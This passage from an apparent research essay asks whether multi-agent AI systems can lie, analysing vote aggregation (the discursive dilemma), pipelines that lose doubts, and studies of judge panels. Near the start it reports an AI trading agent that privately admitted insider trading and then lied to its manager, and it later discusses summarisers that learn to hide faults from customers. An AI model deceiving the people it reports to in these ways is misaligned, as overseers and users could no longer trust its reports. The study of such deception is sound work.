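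The evidence of insincerity is stronger here than in the game. In one run, a Llama 3.1 model wrote in its private reasoning that it had traded on inside information and needed a deceptive reply. It then told the manager that its algorithms had spotted a promising stock. If the agent that speaks for a team does this, the agent lies, and on most accounts of group belief the team lies through it. The joint acceptance account may imply that the team did not lie, as it does for Philip Morris, but the agent would still have lied.

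Training can change this behaviour. After the researchers trained the models on general examples of honesty, none of them about trading, sustained deception by teams fell from 62% to 30% of runs. They then trained larger models to imitate the word choices of a smaller, honest one. This cut the rate from 80% to 3% in runs where the instructions told the agents to behave ethically but the firm's survival was at stake. The models are older than the best current ones, so the rates may not hold for today's systems, but builders still can't assume that their agents will be sincere without training.

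### Do copies of one model count as several members?

All the agents in the sustainability game ran on the same model, as did all the players in each game of *Among Us*. Many real systems are built the same way, which raises the question of whether three copies of a model are three members of a group or one member who speaks three times.

Copies of the same model can be separate speakers. When copies play *Among Us* against each other, the impostor knows who is killing the crew and the crew members don't, and the two sides want opposite things. A single believer could hardly both know and not know who the killer is. Different information, instructions and conversation records are enough to give copies different views, much as people who went to the same school can disagree.

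If nothing in the system is random, three copies with identical instructions and evidence will give the same answer, and counting it three times adds nothing. If the system picks words with some randomness, the copies may disagree, but it is unclear what the disagreement means. When a model's three neutral answers vary, Ren and colleagues conclude that it has no stable belief. A system that puts one question to three copies follows the same procedure, but it treats two yeses and a no as a majority.

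So the release case needs agents whose findings are their own. The voting rule has three views to combine if the agents examined different parts of the software, or if each would report the same fault again on a second run. If the faults they report change from run to run, the system has one unreliable judge. Copies also tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence.

### Can the system itself believe anything?

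In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List pointed out that organised groups and AI systems can both be non-human agents that pursue goals and affect the social world, so they raise similar questions about responsibility. He tentatively argued that some AI systems could, under certain conditions, qualify as responsible moral agents, as companies might. A multi-agent system falls on both sides of this comparison because it is an AI system structured as a group.

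If a company can believe something without having a brain of its own, then lacking a brain doesn't by itself prevent a multi-agent system from believing something. But companies consist of people who have beliefs, and most accounts of group belief derive the company's beliefs from theirs. Someone who doubts that AI agents believe anything can therefore accept that companies have beliefs and still deny that systems of AI agents do.

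The functionalist account carries over most easily, and under it, whether a system believes its verdict depends on what the system does after the vote. A system that collects three reports, prints "The release is ready" and stops has hardly anything that could play the role of a belief. If it stores the verdict, answers later questions in line with it and ships the software, the stored verdict works much as a belief that the release is ready would, and the system has told the user what it believes. But the system might tell the user that the release is ready while holding the software back and sending the three fault reports to another agent for repair. In that case, the judgment that the release is unready guides its actions, and its answer to the user contradicts that judgment. Anyone with access to the system's records can find out which of these it does.

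The method behind MASK would work on a whole system too. A system that draws every answer from one stored verdict will answer consistently, but one that takes a separate vote on each question may contradict itself, as the three judges' majority verdicts do. If its answers do conflict, then by the standard Ren and colleagues apply to single models, the system has no belief on the matter and so can't lie about it.

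An intention to deceive would be harder to find. Something in the system would have to choose the answer because of its effect on the user. The agent that explains the illegal trade does this, but a program that counts votes by a fixed rule does not, because the same votes produce the same answer however the user will interpret it. The program's designers might have kept a rule because it produces reassuring answers, but then the intention is primarily theirs, like that of the executive who kept the opioid company's spokeswoman uninformed.

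### How much sincerity the cases need

Two kinds of system could produce a false answer from sincere agents: one in which the agents vote, and a pipeline, in which each agent works on what earlier ones pass on and the last one states the result. Neither kind needs agents with beliefs in any rich sense. What each agent reports to the rest of the system only has to agree with the answer it would reliably give to a neutral question on the same evidence.

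This is a weak requirement. An agent can meet it and still break its promises, flatter users or hold no belief that a sceptic would recognise. But the figures for code summaries suggest that agents do not always meet it. A developer can check by rerunning each agent on the evidence it had, without mentioning the vote or the other agents, and comparing the answers. Evidence from ordinary use is better for this than invented examples, because a model is less likely to identify it as a test.

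Some readers will deny that AI systems have beliefs. For them, an agent that meets the standard is consistent but not sincere, because it has no beliefs to be sincere about. On the summative account and Lackey's account, a system made only of such agents believes nothing, so it can't lie. Marsili's looser definition doesn't change this, because it relies on confidence, which is also a state of mind. A functionalist could in principle say that the system has a belief that no single agent has, but few people who deny that the agents have beliefs will want to say so.

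The system still gives an answer that contradicts all the findings behind it, and a user still relies on that answer. Any lie must then come from the people who run the system. If they know their rule has turned three findings of "unready" into "ready", and they present the result to users as the agents' verdict, they are saying something they know is false. If they have never checked what the rule does, they have misled the user through carelessness, but no one has lied.

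## Can voting among sincere AI agents produce a lie?

Even if each agent in a system reports the same findings to the others as it would give in answer to a neutral question, a voting rule can turn those findings into an answer that every agent rejects. Whether that answer is a lie depends on how the rule works and on what determines the system's own beliefs.

### How current systems combine answers

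According to *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (Tillmann, 2025), most systems in which several language models discuss a problem settle on an answer in one of three ways. In a majority vote, a program returns the agents' most common answer. In a judge design, another model reads the answers, and often the arguments for them, and decides. In a consensus design, the agents talk until nobody objects, usually with a limit on the number of rounds. Majority voting remains the dominant approach because it is easy to interpret, according to *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

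Commercial products also use judge designs. Thomson Reuters describes one, Model Council, which the search company Perplexity launched in February 2026. It sends each question to three models from different developers, and a fourth "chair" model writes a single answer.

The choice between a vote and a judge may matter little for accuracy. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, compared the two in four multi-agent systems built from small open models. Majority voting got about 56% of answers right on average across four reasoning tests, and a judge model got 55% to 56%. Their method, in which a model compares the evidence at the points where the agents' reasoning diverges, got 59% to 60%.

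When agents vote only on the final answer, they follow the conclusion-based procedure, and three agents who think a release is unready will produce the answer "not ready". The premise-based procedure is used mainly in checklists. Developers often have other models grade an AI system's work against a rubric, a list of criteria that good work has to meet. *AsymmetryZero* (Looram, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework in which a jury of five models votes on each criterion, which passes if more than half accept it. The jurors don't vote on the work as a whole, which passes if the weights of the criteria that passed, added up by a program on a scale of 0 to 100, reach a set threshold.

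Other graders require every item to pass. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), a single model answers each check yes or no, and one "no" fails the work. *CXBench* (2026), which tests AI agents that handle customer service in regulated industries, has one judge model produce a list of findings and an overall verdict. If the verdict is a pass but any finding is a fail, a program changes the verdict to a fail and records the change. The designers added this step because a model's verdict can conflict with its own findings. The discursive dilemma assumes that each member is consistent, so agents that make this mistake would need correcting before anyone could attribute a group's inconsistency to the vote.

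### The release case

Suppose a software release is ready if and only if the automated tests pass, the software is secure, and the licences of any borrowed code allow the company to distribute it. Three agents examine the release, and each finds one fault:

| | Tests pass? | Secure? | Licences clear? | Ready? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
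| Agent 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A program that takes a vote on each check and then combines the results will output "ready". If Looram and colleagues' scoring scheme gave the checks equal weight, the release would score 66.7 out of 100 on each agent's own verdicts and 100 on the panel's. With any passing threshold above 66.7, the release would fail on every agent's verdicts but pass on the panel's.

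*A general method for deciding about logically constrained issues* (2010) points out that if a majority accepts the conclusion, the premise-based procedure accepts it too, because anyone who accepts the conclusion accepts every premise. So voting on the checks can never block a release that most of the agents consider ready, but it can let through one that most or all of them consider unready, which is the worse error for a safety check.

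Porello distinguishes the inferences that members make from those that the group makes. In the release case, each agent infers "not ready" from its own findings, while the program derives "ready" from the vote totals. No agent makes the second inference, so the answer isn't the view of any agent in the system.

### Why the answer may be true

The agents' rejections don't show that the answer is false. *The doctrinal paradox* (2018) measures a judge's competence by the chance of deciding a single premise correctly. Suppose each agent is 90% competent on all three checks, their errors are independent, and each check was as likely to pass as to fail before anyone looked. As in the pay-sacrifice case, a two-to-one vote is then as strong evidence as a single agent's verdict, so each check is 90% likely to pass, and the chance that all three pass is 0.9³, or about 73%.

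Agent 1 sees only its own verdicts. It thinks there is a 10% chance that the tests pass and a 90% chance that each of the other two checks passes, so it puts the chance that the release is ready at 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 8%. If it learned the other two agents' verdicts and trusted them as much as its own, it would also arrive at 73%. The agents all reject the release partly because none of them knows the others' verdicts.

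The 73% figure depends heavily on how good the agents are at the checks they disagree about. If their competence on those checks is below about 79%, the release is more likely to be unready than ready. Agents are also most likely to disagree about questions that are hard to judge. *GIM* (2026) compared five judge models and found that agreement was highest on quantitative criteria (a kappa of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance) and lowest on more subjective ones (0.68). Judging whether a licence permits a particular use is more subjective than judging whether a test passes.

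These numbers matter for Marsili's condition of graded insincerity, on which a group lies only if it is more confident that its statement is false than that it is true. He leaves open how to work out a group's confidence, and in the release case the method decides the verdict:

| How to calculate the system's confidence | Chance that the release is ready | Is "ready" insincere? |
|---|---|---|
| Average the agents' confidence in the release | 8% | Yes |
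| Average their confidence in each check, then multiply | 25% | Yes |
| Treat their verdicts as independent evidence | 73% | No |

If a system had calculated the 73% and relied on it, it would be hard to accuse the system of lying. But a program that only counts votes has not calculated that figure, and a developer who cites it afterwards is describing what the system could have concluded. Without the calculation, the best guide to the system's confidence is what its agents think, and they think the release is probably unready.

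Even a true answer could still be a lie on the common definition, as Ibbieta's was.

### One rule or two

The table compares the system's answers under the three output rules with its beliefs under the five accounts of group belief. An answer is "insincere" here if the system believes the opposite. Insincerity is necessary but not sufficient for a lie under the Group Lie Schema.

| Account of group belief | What the system believes | Conclusion-based rule: "not ready" | Proposition-wise majority: "all checks pass, not ready" | Premise-based rule: "ready" |
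|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summative | Not ready | Sincere | Contradictory | Insincere |
| Joint acceptance, if the agents agreed to abide by the votes on the checks | Ready | Insincere | Contradictory | Sincere |
| Joint acceptance, if they agreed to abide by a vote on the release | Not ready | Sincere | Contradictory | Insincere |
| Premise-based | Ready | Insincere | Contradictory | Sincere |
| Group Agent Account, counting only reasons for rejecting the release | Not ready | Sincere | Contradictory | Insincere |
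| Group Agent Account, counting all the agents' judgments | Nothing either way | No belief to match or contradict | Contradictory | No belief to match or contradict |
| Functionalist, if the system goes on to ship the release | Ready | Insincere | Contradictory | Sincere |
| Functionalist, if the system holds the release back | Not ready | Sincere | Contradictory | Insincere |

If the same rule determines a system's answer and its belief from the same verdicts, the answer and belief must match, so the system can be wrong but not insincere. A system of sincere agents can therefore lie through voting only if one rule determines what it says, another determines what it believes, and the two rules give different results for the agents' verdicts. They do in the release case, but they would give the same result for most sets of verdicts.

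This result explains why the accounts classify the same event so differently. People who think "ready" is insincere identify the group's belief by counting the agents who reject the release, while people who think it is sincere derive that belief from the votes on the checks, as the program does with its answer. The result also means that a company could protect itself by using the same rule to determine both the group's belief and its answer, which is a version of Lackey's complaint that groups could choose their beliefs.

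The premise-based account has an odd consequence in the case shown in the table. Suppose the agents vote only on whether the release is ready, and the system reports their unanimous view that it isn't. On the premise-based account, the system believes the release is ready, so it is insincere when it says exactly what all its agents think. A defender can reply that a group has premise-based beliefs only if it uses the premise-based procedure to reach its conclusions. That restriction is sensible, but under it a system with only one procedure never counts as insincere.

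The joint acceptance account also requires the agents to agree to abide by the result of the vote. If a developer writes the voting rule into a program and never tells them about it, they haven't agreed, so the system has no view. They come closer to agreeing if their instructions explain how the system will use their votes and they then treat the result as settled.

A real system can tell users that a release is ready while holding the software back if it uses different rules for the two decisions. It might answer users based on the votes on each check, but decide whether to ship by counting the agents who object. *CXBench* prevents this kind of mismatch within a single judge by making the judge's findings override its overall verdict. The same program would work for a panel if every part of the system used the reconciled verdict.

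Proposition-wise majority produces a contradiction instead of a lie. A user who reads that all three checks pass, that nothing else matters, and that the release isn't ready will see that something has gone wrong. One could object that a system with these contradictory beliefs also believes everything that follows from them, including that the release is ready and that it isn't. It would then believe that any verdict it gives is false, so every verdict would meet the schema's belief condition. Marsili's comparison gives a better result, because a system that accepts both sides equally is not more confident in either.

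### Which grounds count

Lackey's Group Agent Account appears twice in the table because her condition about grounds doesn't settle the case. All three agents believe that the release isn't ready, so the system believes it too, unless their combined grounds are substantively incoherent. If the grounds are only the agents' reasons for rejecting the release (a failed test, a security hole and an unclear licence), they are coherent, because all three problems could be real. The answer "ready" then contradicts the system's belief. If the grounds include everything the agents concluded, they are incoherent, because for every check one agent denies what the other two accept. The system then has no belief about the release, so "ready" can't be a lie.

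Lackey needs the narrow reading for her own example of a company with three directors. That reading counts only the reasons for the conclusion, and on it, the problems she finds in assessing and using a belief with incoherent grounds mostly don't arise for the AI agents. If an engineer repairs the failed test, Agent 1 loses its reason for rejecting the release, but the other two keep theirs. The system can also use the conclusion that the release isn't ready to plan, by holding the release back and sending all three faults for repair.

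The agents' other judgments do affect what happens after that. Once the test is repaired, Agent 1 will want to release the software, while Agent 2 will still want someone to fix the security hole. So the agents agree that the software isn't ready today but disagree about what would make it ready. Their disagreement is a reason to doubt that the system has a view about how to fix the software, but a poor reason to deny that it has a view about whether to release it today. The wide reading also implies, awkwardly, that if the system said "not ready", it wouldn't be reporting a belief of its own, even though all three agents agree.

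### Did anything in the system intend to deceive?

Lackey's definition of lying also requires an intention to be deceptive. None of the agents has that intention, since none of them chose the answer or knew what it would be, and a program that counts votes by a fixed rule doesn't have it either. So on her definition the release system hasn't lied, even if "ready" contradicts what the system believes.

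The verdict is less obvious if a language model chooses the rule. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) studied models that make a recommendation to a group whose members want different things. When the models could decide how to combine the members' preferences, Claude and Qwen moved towards the results of one rule, while GPT moved away from them in one experiment and hardly changed in the other. The results also changed when the same preferences were rerun or presented differently, so the models didn't seem to follow any stable policy.

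A model that chose among voting rules in such an unstable way would sometimes pick the rule that yields "ready", but not in order to deceive anyone. A developer could test for a deceptive intention by keeping the agents' verdicts fixed and changing only what the user hopes to hear. If the model combined votes on the checks when the user was eager to release and counted the agents' overall verdicts when the user was cautious, its choice of rule would depend on the effect of the answer, which a functionalist could reasonably call an intention to mislead.

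Marsili's definition doesn't require the intention, so it counts the answer as a lie on the accounts that make "ready" insincere. The condition that a liar must know what it is asserting again makes the verdict more plausible. The agents finish their work before the program calculates the answer, and they are never told what it is. If the system knows only what its agents know, its first answer is a mistake, like the opioid spokeswoman's. But if the program adds the answer to a record that the agents read, they all still reject it, and the system gives the next user the same answer, then the system is knowingly asserting something it believes is false.

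### How often would agents vote like this?

No published study seems to have counted how often a panel of language models votes to accept every item on a list while all its members reject the conclusion. If three agents, each 80% accurate, judge three items that should all pass, the usual formula puts the rate at 1.3%. But the formula assumes that errors are independent, which isn't true of AI agents, and the agents don't all judge alike.

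Looram and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of the rate for larger panels. Their jury of five leading open models split three to two on 8.9% of criteria on average, while a jury of five small models did so on 28.7% to 32.4%. In a task with three criteria, every juror can reject at least one criterion while all three pass only if at least two of them pass by three votes to two. If splits are independent across criteria and dissents are random across jurors, this pattern occurs in fewer than 0.2% of tasks with the stronger jury and fewer than 2% with the weaker one. The study's tasks averaged fewer than two jury-graded criteria each, so the pattern was impossible in many of them.

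Dissents aren't random, though, because some models are simply stricter than others:

- In *ComplexIF* (2026), three judges graded the same responses from 14 models. GPT-5.5 was the strictest judge for 13 of the 14, and Claude Opus 4.6 was the most lenient for 12.
- In *Autorubric* (2026), two judges applied 931 criteria to the work of three systems, which gave 2,793 pairs of verdicts. The judges disagreed in 600 pairs, and in 75% of those Gemini 3 Flash accepted what Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected.
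- *Judging the Judges* (2026) examined the answers on which two judges' ratings differed too much for the researchers to use them in training. GPT-4o-mini gave the higher rating in 99.61% of them.

If judges differed only in strictness, the dilemma could never arise, because they could be ordered from most lenient to strictest, and List showed that this kind of order prevents it. Real judges come close to this, but a quarter of the disagreements in *Autorubric* went the opposite way, which leaves some room for the dilemma.

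Agents with different jobs are much more likely to produce the pattern in the table. Suppose Agent 1 runs the tests, Agent 2 looks for security holes and Agent 3 reads the licences, and each assumes that the parts it hasn't examined are fine. If a part is faulty, the agent that examined it votes that it fails the check, and the other two vote that it passes without having looked. If all three parts are faulty, the votes will match the table, however accurate the agents are in their own areas. The calculation that made the answer 73% likely to be true no longer applies, because two of the three votes on each check carry no information.

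### Shared errors

Models from different developers often make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences are logically related and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were right on 29% of the pairs and all nine were wrong on 5.1%. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on less than 0.1%. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By a standard formula for correlated samples, the nine votes carried as much information as 2.2 independent ones.

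*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) also found that ten open models were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, and that using different model families, prompts or training runs did not remove their shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer, so more accurate agents may be less independent.

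Shared errors make the release case rarer, because it requires split votes. Suppose the three agents share a single judgment, right or wrong, on 39% of the checks and judge the rest independently, which gives their errors the correlation that Kohli measured. If each agent judges each check with 80% accuracy, the chance that all three reject a sound release while every check passes by majority vote falls from 1.3% to about 0.3%.

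But the chance that all three agents miss a real fault in a given check rises from 0.8% to about 8%. When that happens, the system announces that the check passed, and every agent believes it. So correlated agents are less likely to produce an answer that none of them believes, but much more likely to produce a false answer that all of them believe. On every account of group belief, that false answer is an honest mistake, but it harms the user just as much.

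### Talking it over

Discussion can remove the divergence in two opposite ways, depending on which question the agents discuss. If they discuss whether the release is ready, they start in agreement and will probably stay there. If they discuss each check in turn, every discussion starts with two agents who think the check passes and one who has found a fault.

*Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) studied groups of three agents that began split two to one and ended in agreement. In 73% to 83% of cases, depending on the model, the group settled on the answer that two agents had supported at the start. When a group agreed on a wrong answer, that answer also came most often from the original majority. Three such discussions could persuade each agent in turn that the fault it had found wasn't real. All three would then sincerely believe that the release is ready, so the group wouldn't be lying under any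 account of group belief, even if all the faults were real.

This has happened in experiments. In *SLMJury* (2026), three copies of a small model debated as judges. When they initially disagreed, mistaken agents persuaded the correct one in 35% to 40% of cases. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) found that groups often end up with the view the underlying model would have given if asked directly, even when the agents start with different evidence. In Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues' *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems* (2026), agents played different members of a clinic's staff and rated how much waiting times and staff time mattered. Discussion could erase the differences between the roles, while averaging the ratings preserved them.

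Some models are less easily swayed. Ruan and colleagues let three models see one another's answers to 100 questions from a general knowledge test. Llama 3.1-8B changed its answer on 64 and its accuracy rose from 43% to 79%, while DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on one. Weak agents can gain a lot from seeing stronger agents' answers, and strong agents may keep their own. But copies of the same model often gain little from one another. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), debate between copies brought them to agreement on 82% to 90% of hard questions without making them more accurate than agents that checked their own work alone.

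Agents may not reach agreement on questions of value either. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) reports that when groups of five models discussed topics from citizens' assemblies, they began with about a third of the diversity of views found among people. Their views then moved further apart, whereas people's views usually grow closer. A release checklist has right answers, so the evidence from factual questions is the better guide to it.

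### How to measure the rate

Developers already have most of what an experiment on the release case would need. Researchers would plant known faults in software and have three agents judge every check for each release. Each agent would then say in a fresh conversation whether the release is ready, so that it isn't prompted to make its overall view match its earlier judgments. The researchers would count the releases that pass every check by majority vote but that most or all of the agents reject.

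Researchers should run the same test with copies of one model, with models from different developers, and with specialists that each see only part of the evidence. To find out how much shared errors matter, they could recombine verdicts on different releases, which keeps each agent's accuracy the same but breaks the link between the agents' mistakes. Repeating each judgment would show whether the dissents are stable. There is some reason to expect that they are, since *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) found that three repeated verdicts on the same criterion were unanimous 96% of the time. If the true rate is near 0.3%, a thousand releases would contain only about three examples, so the study would need around ten thousand. Looram and colleagues' software records every juror's vote, so anyone with enough of its logs could start with those, though they contain no separate overall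 verdicts.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to ask the agents whether they agree with the derived conclusion. If the votes on the checks imply that the release is ready but all three agents still say it isn't, the system should not announce that it is. The question needs careful wording, because models often change their answers just because they are asked again. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) found that GPT-4o changed 37% to 39% of its answers when it reconsidered them without seeing other agents' answers. Of the answers that did not change, about 29% changed to match another agent's once the model saw what the others had answered. With the earlier answer held fixed, a neutral request to answer again changed 8.8% of answers, and an explicit request to reconsider changed 16.7%.

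It is therefore better to ask each agent for its overall verdict before revealing the result of the votes, and then to compare the two. When they conflict, the developer still has to decide which to trust. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) tested whether models check answers against reference texts more accurately item by item or as a whole. Judging as a whole was more accurate by 7 to 16 percentage points on one set of questions, but judging item by item was more accurate on another, so neither verdict should automatically take priority.

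With five jurors and three checks, requiring four votes instead of three to pass each check prevents the extreme case, in which every juror rejects the release but every check passes. In Looram and colleagues' study, the higher threshold would have changed the result for at most 8.9% of criteria with the stronger jury and up to about 30% with the weaker one. The quota rules that Liu and Xia analyse allow a different threshold for each question, so a developer could require more votes for security than for licences.

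With three agents, however, the threshold has to be unanimity, which blocks many sound releases. If the agents are 90% accurate and independent, a sound release gets all nine necessary votes only 39% of the time. With the shared errors described above, the figure rises to about 50%. Unanimity also lets the strictest agent decide, and that agent may reject things for reasons no other agent shares.

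For specialists, abstaining is a better solution. If each agent votes only on the part it has examined, the release in the table receives three votes against and none in favour, and the system correctly says that it isn't ready. Developers shouldn't leave it to the model to decide when to abstain. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) gave judges conflicting evidence and the option to label it as conflicting, but they often chose a side anyway. Making them list the evidence for and against before deciding corrected only about half of these errors. It would be more reliable for the program to discard votes on anything the agent hasn't examined, and to withhold an answer when the votes on the checks conflict with the agents' overall verdicts. A system that gives no answer hasn't lied, because it hasn't asserted anything, though its users may reasonably expect to be told why it gave none.

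Reporting the split does tell them. An answer such as "each check passed by two votes to one, but all three agents advise against release" is accurate on every account of group belief, and it lets the user look into the faults. A report that gave only the votes on the checks would be true but misleading, like Nicotella's advertisements. Labels that summarise the votes can also mislead. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests treating a unanimous panel of three as highly confident and a two-to-one split as moderately confident. But when Kohli's nine judges were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time. Moderate confidence in each of three checks also doesn't justify moderate confidence in the release, since even at 79% each, the chance that all three pass is only about one half.

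## Can a pipeline of sincere AI agents produce a lie?

In a pipeline, each AI agent works on what earlier agents send it, and the last one states the system's answer. Unlike in a vote, no counting rule turns the agents' views into that answer. So if every agent is sincere and the answer still misrepresents what the system has found, either the messages between the agents must have left something out or the last agent must have wrongly inferred something from them.

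### A writer that sees only the summary

Suppose a company's payment service fails overnight, and a customer asks whether yesterday's software update caused the failure. Four research agents each investigate one part of the question. A summariser condenses their findings into a paragraph, which a writer turns into an answer. The writer never sees the logs, the code or the researchers' notes. This saves money because the writer has less to read, and it works well as long as the summary contains what the writer needs.

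The writer is in much the same position as the opioid company's uninformed spokeswoman, except that she knew she was guessing, while the writer usually has no sign that anything is missing. Her answer also contradicted what the directors already believed, whereas the researchers may have no view on the customer's question, because each has looked at only a quarter of it.

Lackey's theory allows for statements like the writer's. The pipeline closely fits a case she described to Marshall in their 3:AM Magazine interview, in which a spokesperson conveys the combined result of the members' data. The members couldn't report that result themselves because they don't know it. With the writer as spokesperson, the answer can be the system's own testimony.

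She denies that a group can believe what no member believes. On her view, pooling sincere findings can lead a pipeline to state a false conclusion that none of its researchers has considered, but the statement is a lie only if some agent in the pipeline already thinks it's false.

### Four claims that are each probably true

Suppose the update caused the failure if and only if four claims are true: the update changed how the login service stores data, the change slowed logins, the slow logins blocked payments, and the blockage lasted long enough to shut down the payment service. Each researcher is 80% sure of a different claim, has no opinion on the others, and reports its own claim as true. The reports leave out some doubt, but they are sincere because each researcher thinks its claim is very probably true. The summariser lists the four findings, and the writer tells the customer that the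 update caused the failure.

If the claims are independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The answer is therefore more likely to be false than true, although no agent has passed on anything it considered unlikely. With three claims instead of four, the chance is about 51%. Longer chains need much stronger links:

| Confidence in each claim | Three claims | Four claims | Seven claims |
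|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 51% | 41% | 21% |
| 90% | 73% | 66% | 48% |
| 95% | 86% | 81% | 70% |

These figures depend on the claims being independent. If four claims at 80% tend to be true or false together, the chance that they are all true could be as high as 80%. If no two of them can be false at once, the chance is only 20%.

In the release case, all three agents rejected the system's answer, but here no agent rejects it. The researchers have no view on it, and the summariser and the writer have good reason to accept it because they have read four plain statements of fact.

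By Marsili's test of graded insincerity, the system is insincere if it is more confident that its answer is false than that the answer is true. One could argue that the system is insincere, because the researchers' doubts are part of it, and anyone who asked about them and multiplied the figures would get 41%. But then the system would be sincere with three researchers and insincere with four, even though the writer would be equally sure of both answers and nothing else in the system would treat them differently.

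A person who reasoned like this wouldn't be lying. A detective who is 80% sure of each of four clues might conclude that the butler did it, without noticing how the doubts add up. Her evidence supports only 41% confidence, so she is overconfident but sincere. Likewise, the researchers' doubts support only 41% confidence in the system's answer, but nothing in the system has drawn that conclusion, so the answer is an error rather than a lie.

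That changes if something in the system does the calculation and uses it. Suppose a program multiplies the researchers' confidence levels and sends any conclusion below 50% to a person for review, but never gives the writer the figure. The system then treats the conclusion as doubtful while presenting it to the customer as fact. But developers have little incentive to build in the calculation. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an agent's errors can compound as it builds on its own earlier steps, yet most tests of agents measure only whether they complete a task, not whether they signal that they are likely to fail.

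The accounts of group belief don't make the original answer insincere either. A lie would require the system to hold a contrary belief, and on the summative account and Lackey's it doesn't, because no agent does. On the premise-based account, the system believes the conclusion if one researcher's report is enough for it to accept a claim. On the joint acceptance account, it believes the conclusion if the agents have agreed to let the writer's answer stand as the system's view.

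The company that runs the system may still be at fault. In the same interview, Lackey discusses a corporation that divides information among its employees so that none of them knows enough to make it guilty of an offence. A legal doctrine of collective knowledge deals with this by adding the employees' knowledge together. Lackey thinks this is unnecessary, because we can hold a group responsible for what it should have known. What a group should have known depends on what its members know and on the standards that apply to them, such as a duty to share information.

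Lackey's approach suits the pipeline better than the legal doctrine does. Adding up the four reports, as the doctrine would, credits the system with knowing that the update caused the failure, when there is a 59% chance that it didn't. Under Lackey's approach, the company was careless because it should have realised that four doubtful findings don't support a firm conclusion, and it was worse than careless if it designed the pipeline to keep the doubts from being considered together.

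### A system that acts on what it doesn't say

Suppose the company has installed a new version of its software, and a monitoring agent finds that it is corrupting customers' files. The agent records the fault, stops further installations, and schedules a rollback (a return to the previous version) for that night. Meanwhile, a customer asks how the new version is doing. The writer's summary covers only the tests that the version passed before release, so the writer answers that all is well. The monitoring agent and the writer have both said what they take to be true.

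A functionalist has a much stronger case here than in the first example. The 41% figure had no effect on anything the system did, whereas the monitoring agent's finding has stopped the installations and will trigger the rollback. The simplest explanation of this behaviour is that the system believes the new version is faulty. If it does, its answer to the customer contradicts that belief.

Other accounts give the finding less weight. On a summative account that requires most members to share a belief, the group doesn't believe that the version is faulty, because only one agent does. Lackey's account might still count this as a group belief if the monitoring agent is the only operative member on questions about faults. Hormio would probably go further and say that the group knows about the fault, since she thinks a choir knows its concert dates when the three members who book the concerts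 know them. On a joint acceptance account, the answer would depend on whether the agents have agreed to treat the monitoring agent's findings as settled.

The functionalist's case isn't conclusive, because the rollback might show only that the system takes the risk seriously. A cautious developer might roll back any release with even a 10% chance of corrupting files. Belief is a better explanation if the system rolls back only after confirming a fault and also starts to repair the damaged files. But the writer's view guides behaviour too, since the system may go on recommending the new version to other customers. A functionalist could therefore conclude that the system has two conflicting beliefs, or no settled belief. If the writer corrects its answer on learning of the rollback, but the rollback goes ahead whatever the writer has said, the monitoring agent's finding is the better candidate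 for the system's belief.

Even so, it is hard to find an intention to deceive. As in the opioid case, the writer would have given the same answer if the monitoring agent had found nothing. Nothing in the system chose the message for its effect on the customer. So on Lackey's definition, the system hasn't lied, even if it has said something it believes is false.

A different summariser could change this verdict. If it is told to omit all internal maintenance, it will leave out successful repairs as well as faults, and the customer's false impression is a side effect. If it instead selects findings by whether they reflect well on the software, it will reliably hide the faults, and a functionalist could call this an intention to mislead. But if a developer wrote the instruction in order to hide faults from customers, the intention is primarily the developer's.

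It is also possible that nobody wrote such an instruction. If developers train a summariser to produce summaries that customers like, it may learn to leave out bad news. Every sentence in its summaries could still be true. The system would then have a stable tendency to hide faults from customers, even though no person meant to hide them. This may be the most plausible way for a pipeline to acquire a deceptive intention of its own.

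Marsili's definition of lying doesn't require an intention to deceive. If the system believes that the version is faulty, "all is well" is a lie, unless we add the condition that a liar must know what it is asserting. With that condition, the first answer would be a mistake, because the monitoring agent doesn't read the messages to customers. If the monitoring agent then read that answer and the system repeated it the next morning, the repetition would be much harder to excuse.

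### What gets lost between agents

In both cases, the writer goes wrong because a doubt or a finding never reaches it. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how doubts get lost. An agent that was sure of its answer and an agent that nearly gave a different one may pass on the same words, so the next agent trusts both equally.

To test whether the doubts survive inside the model, researchers had a small model, Qwen-1.5B, answer each question in a standard test several times. They counted the model as uncertain when its answers differed in meaning, then compared several signals it might pass to another agent. The model's internal states were a better guide to its uncertainty than the answer alone, a single confidence score or a verbal description of its doubts. So a model can have doubts that its message omits. The omission doesn't make the message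 insincere, because the model still prefers the answer it gave to the alternatives.

*Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) examined whether ordinary summaries keep an explicit warning. An agent's message claimed that an action was authorised but said that nobody had verified this. Language models then summarised the message or compressed it into a note for later use, without any instruction to hide the warning. Two stronger models, which didn't know where each text came from, classified 60 summaries and 250 notes. The warning was lost in 10% to 13% of summaries, and in 36% (Mistral-7B) to 90% (Llama-3.1-8B) of notes. One note said to reset a chief executive's password "as per authorization".

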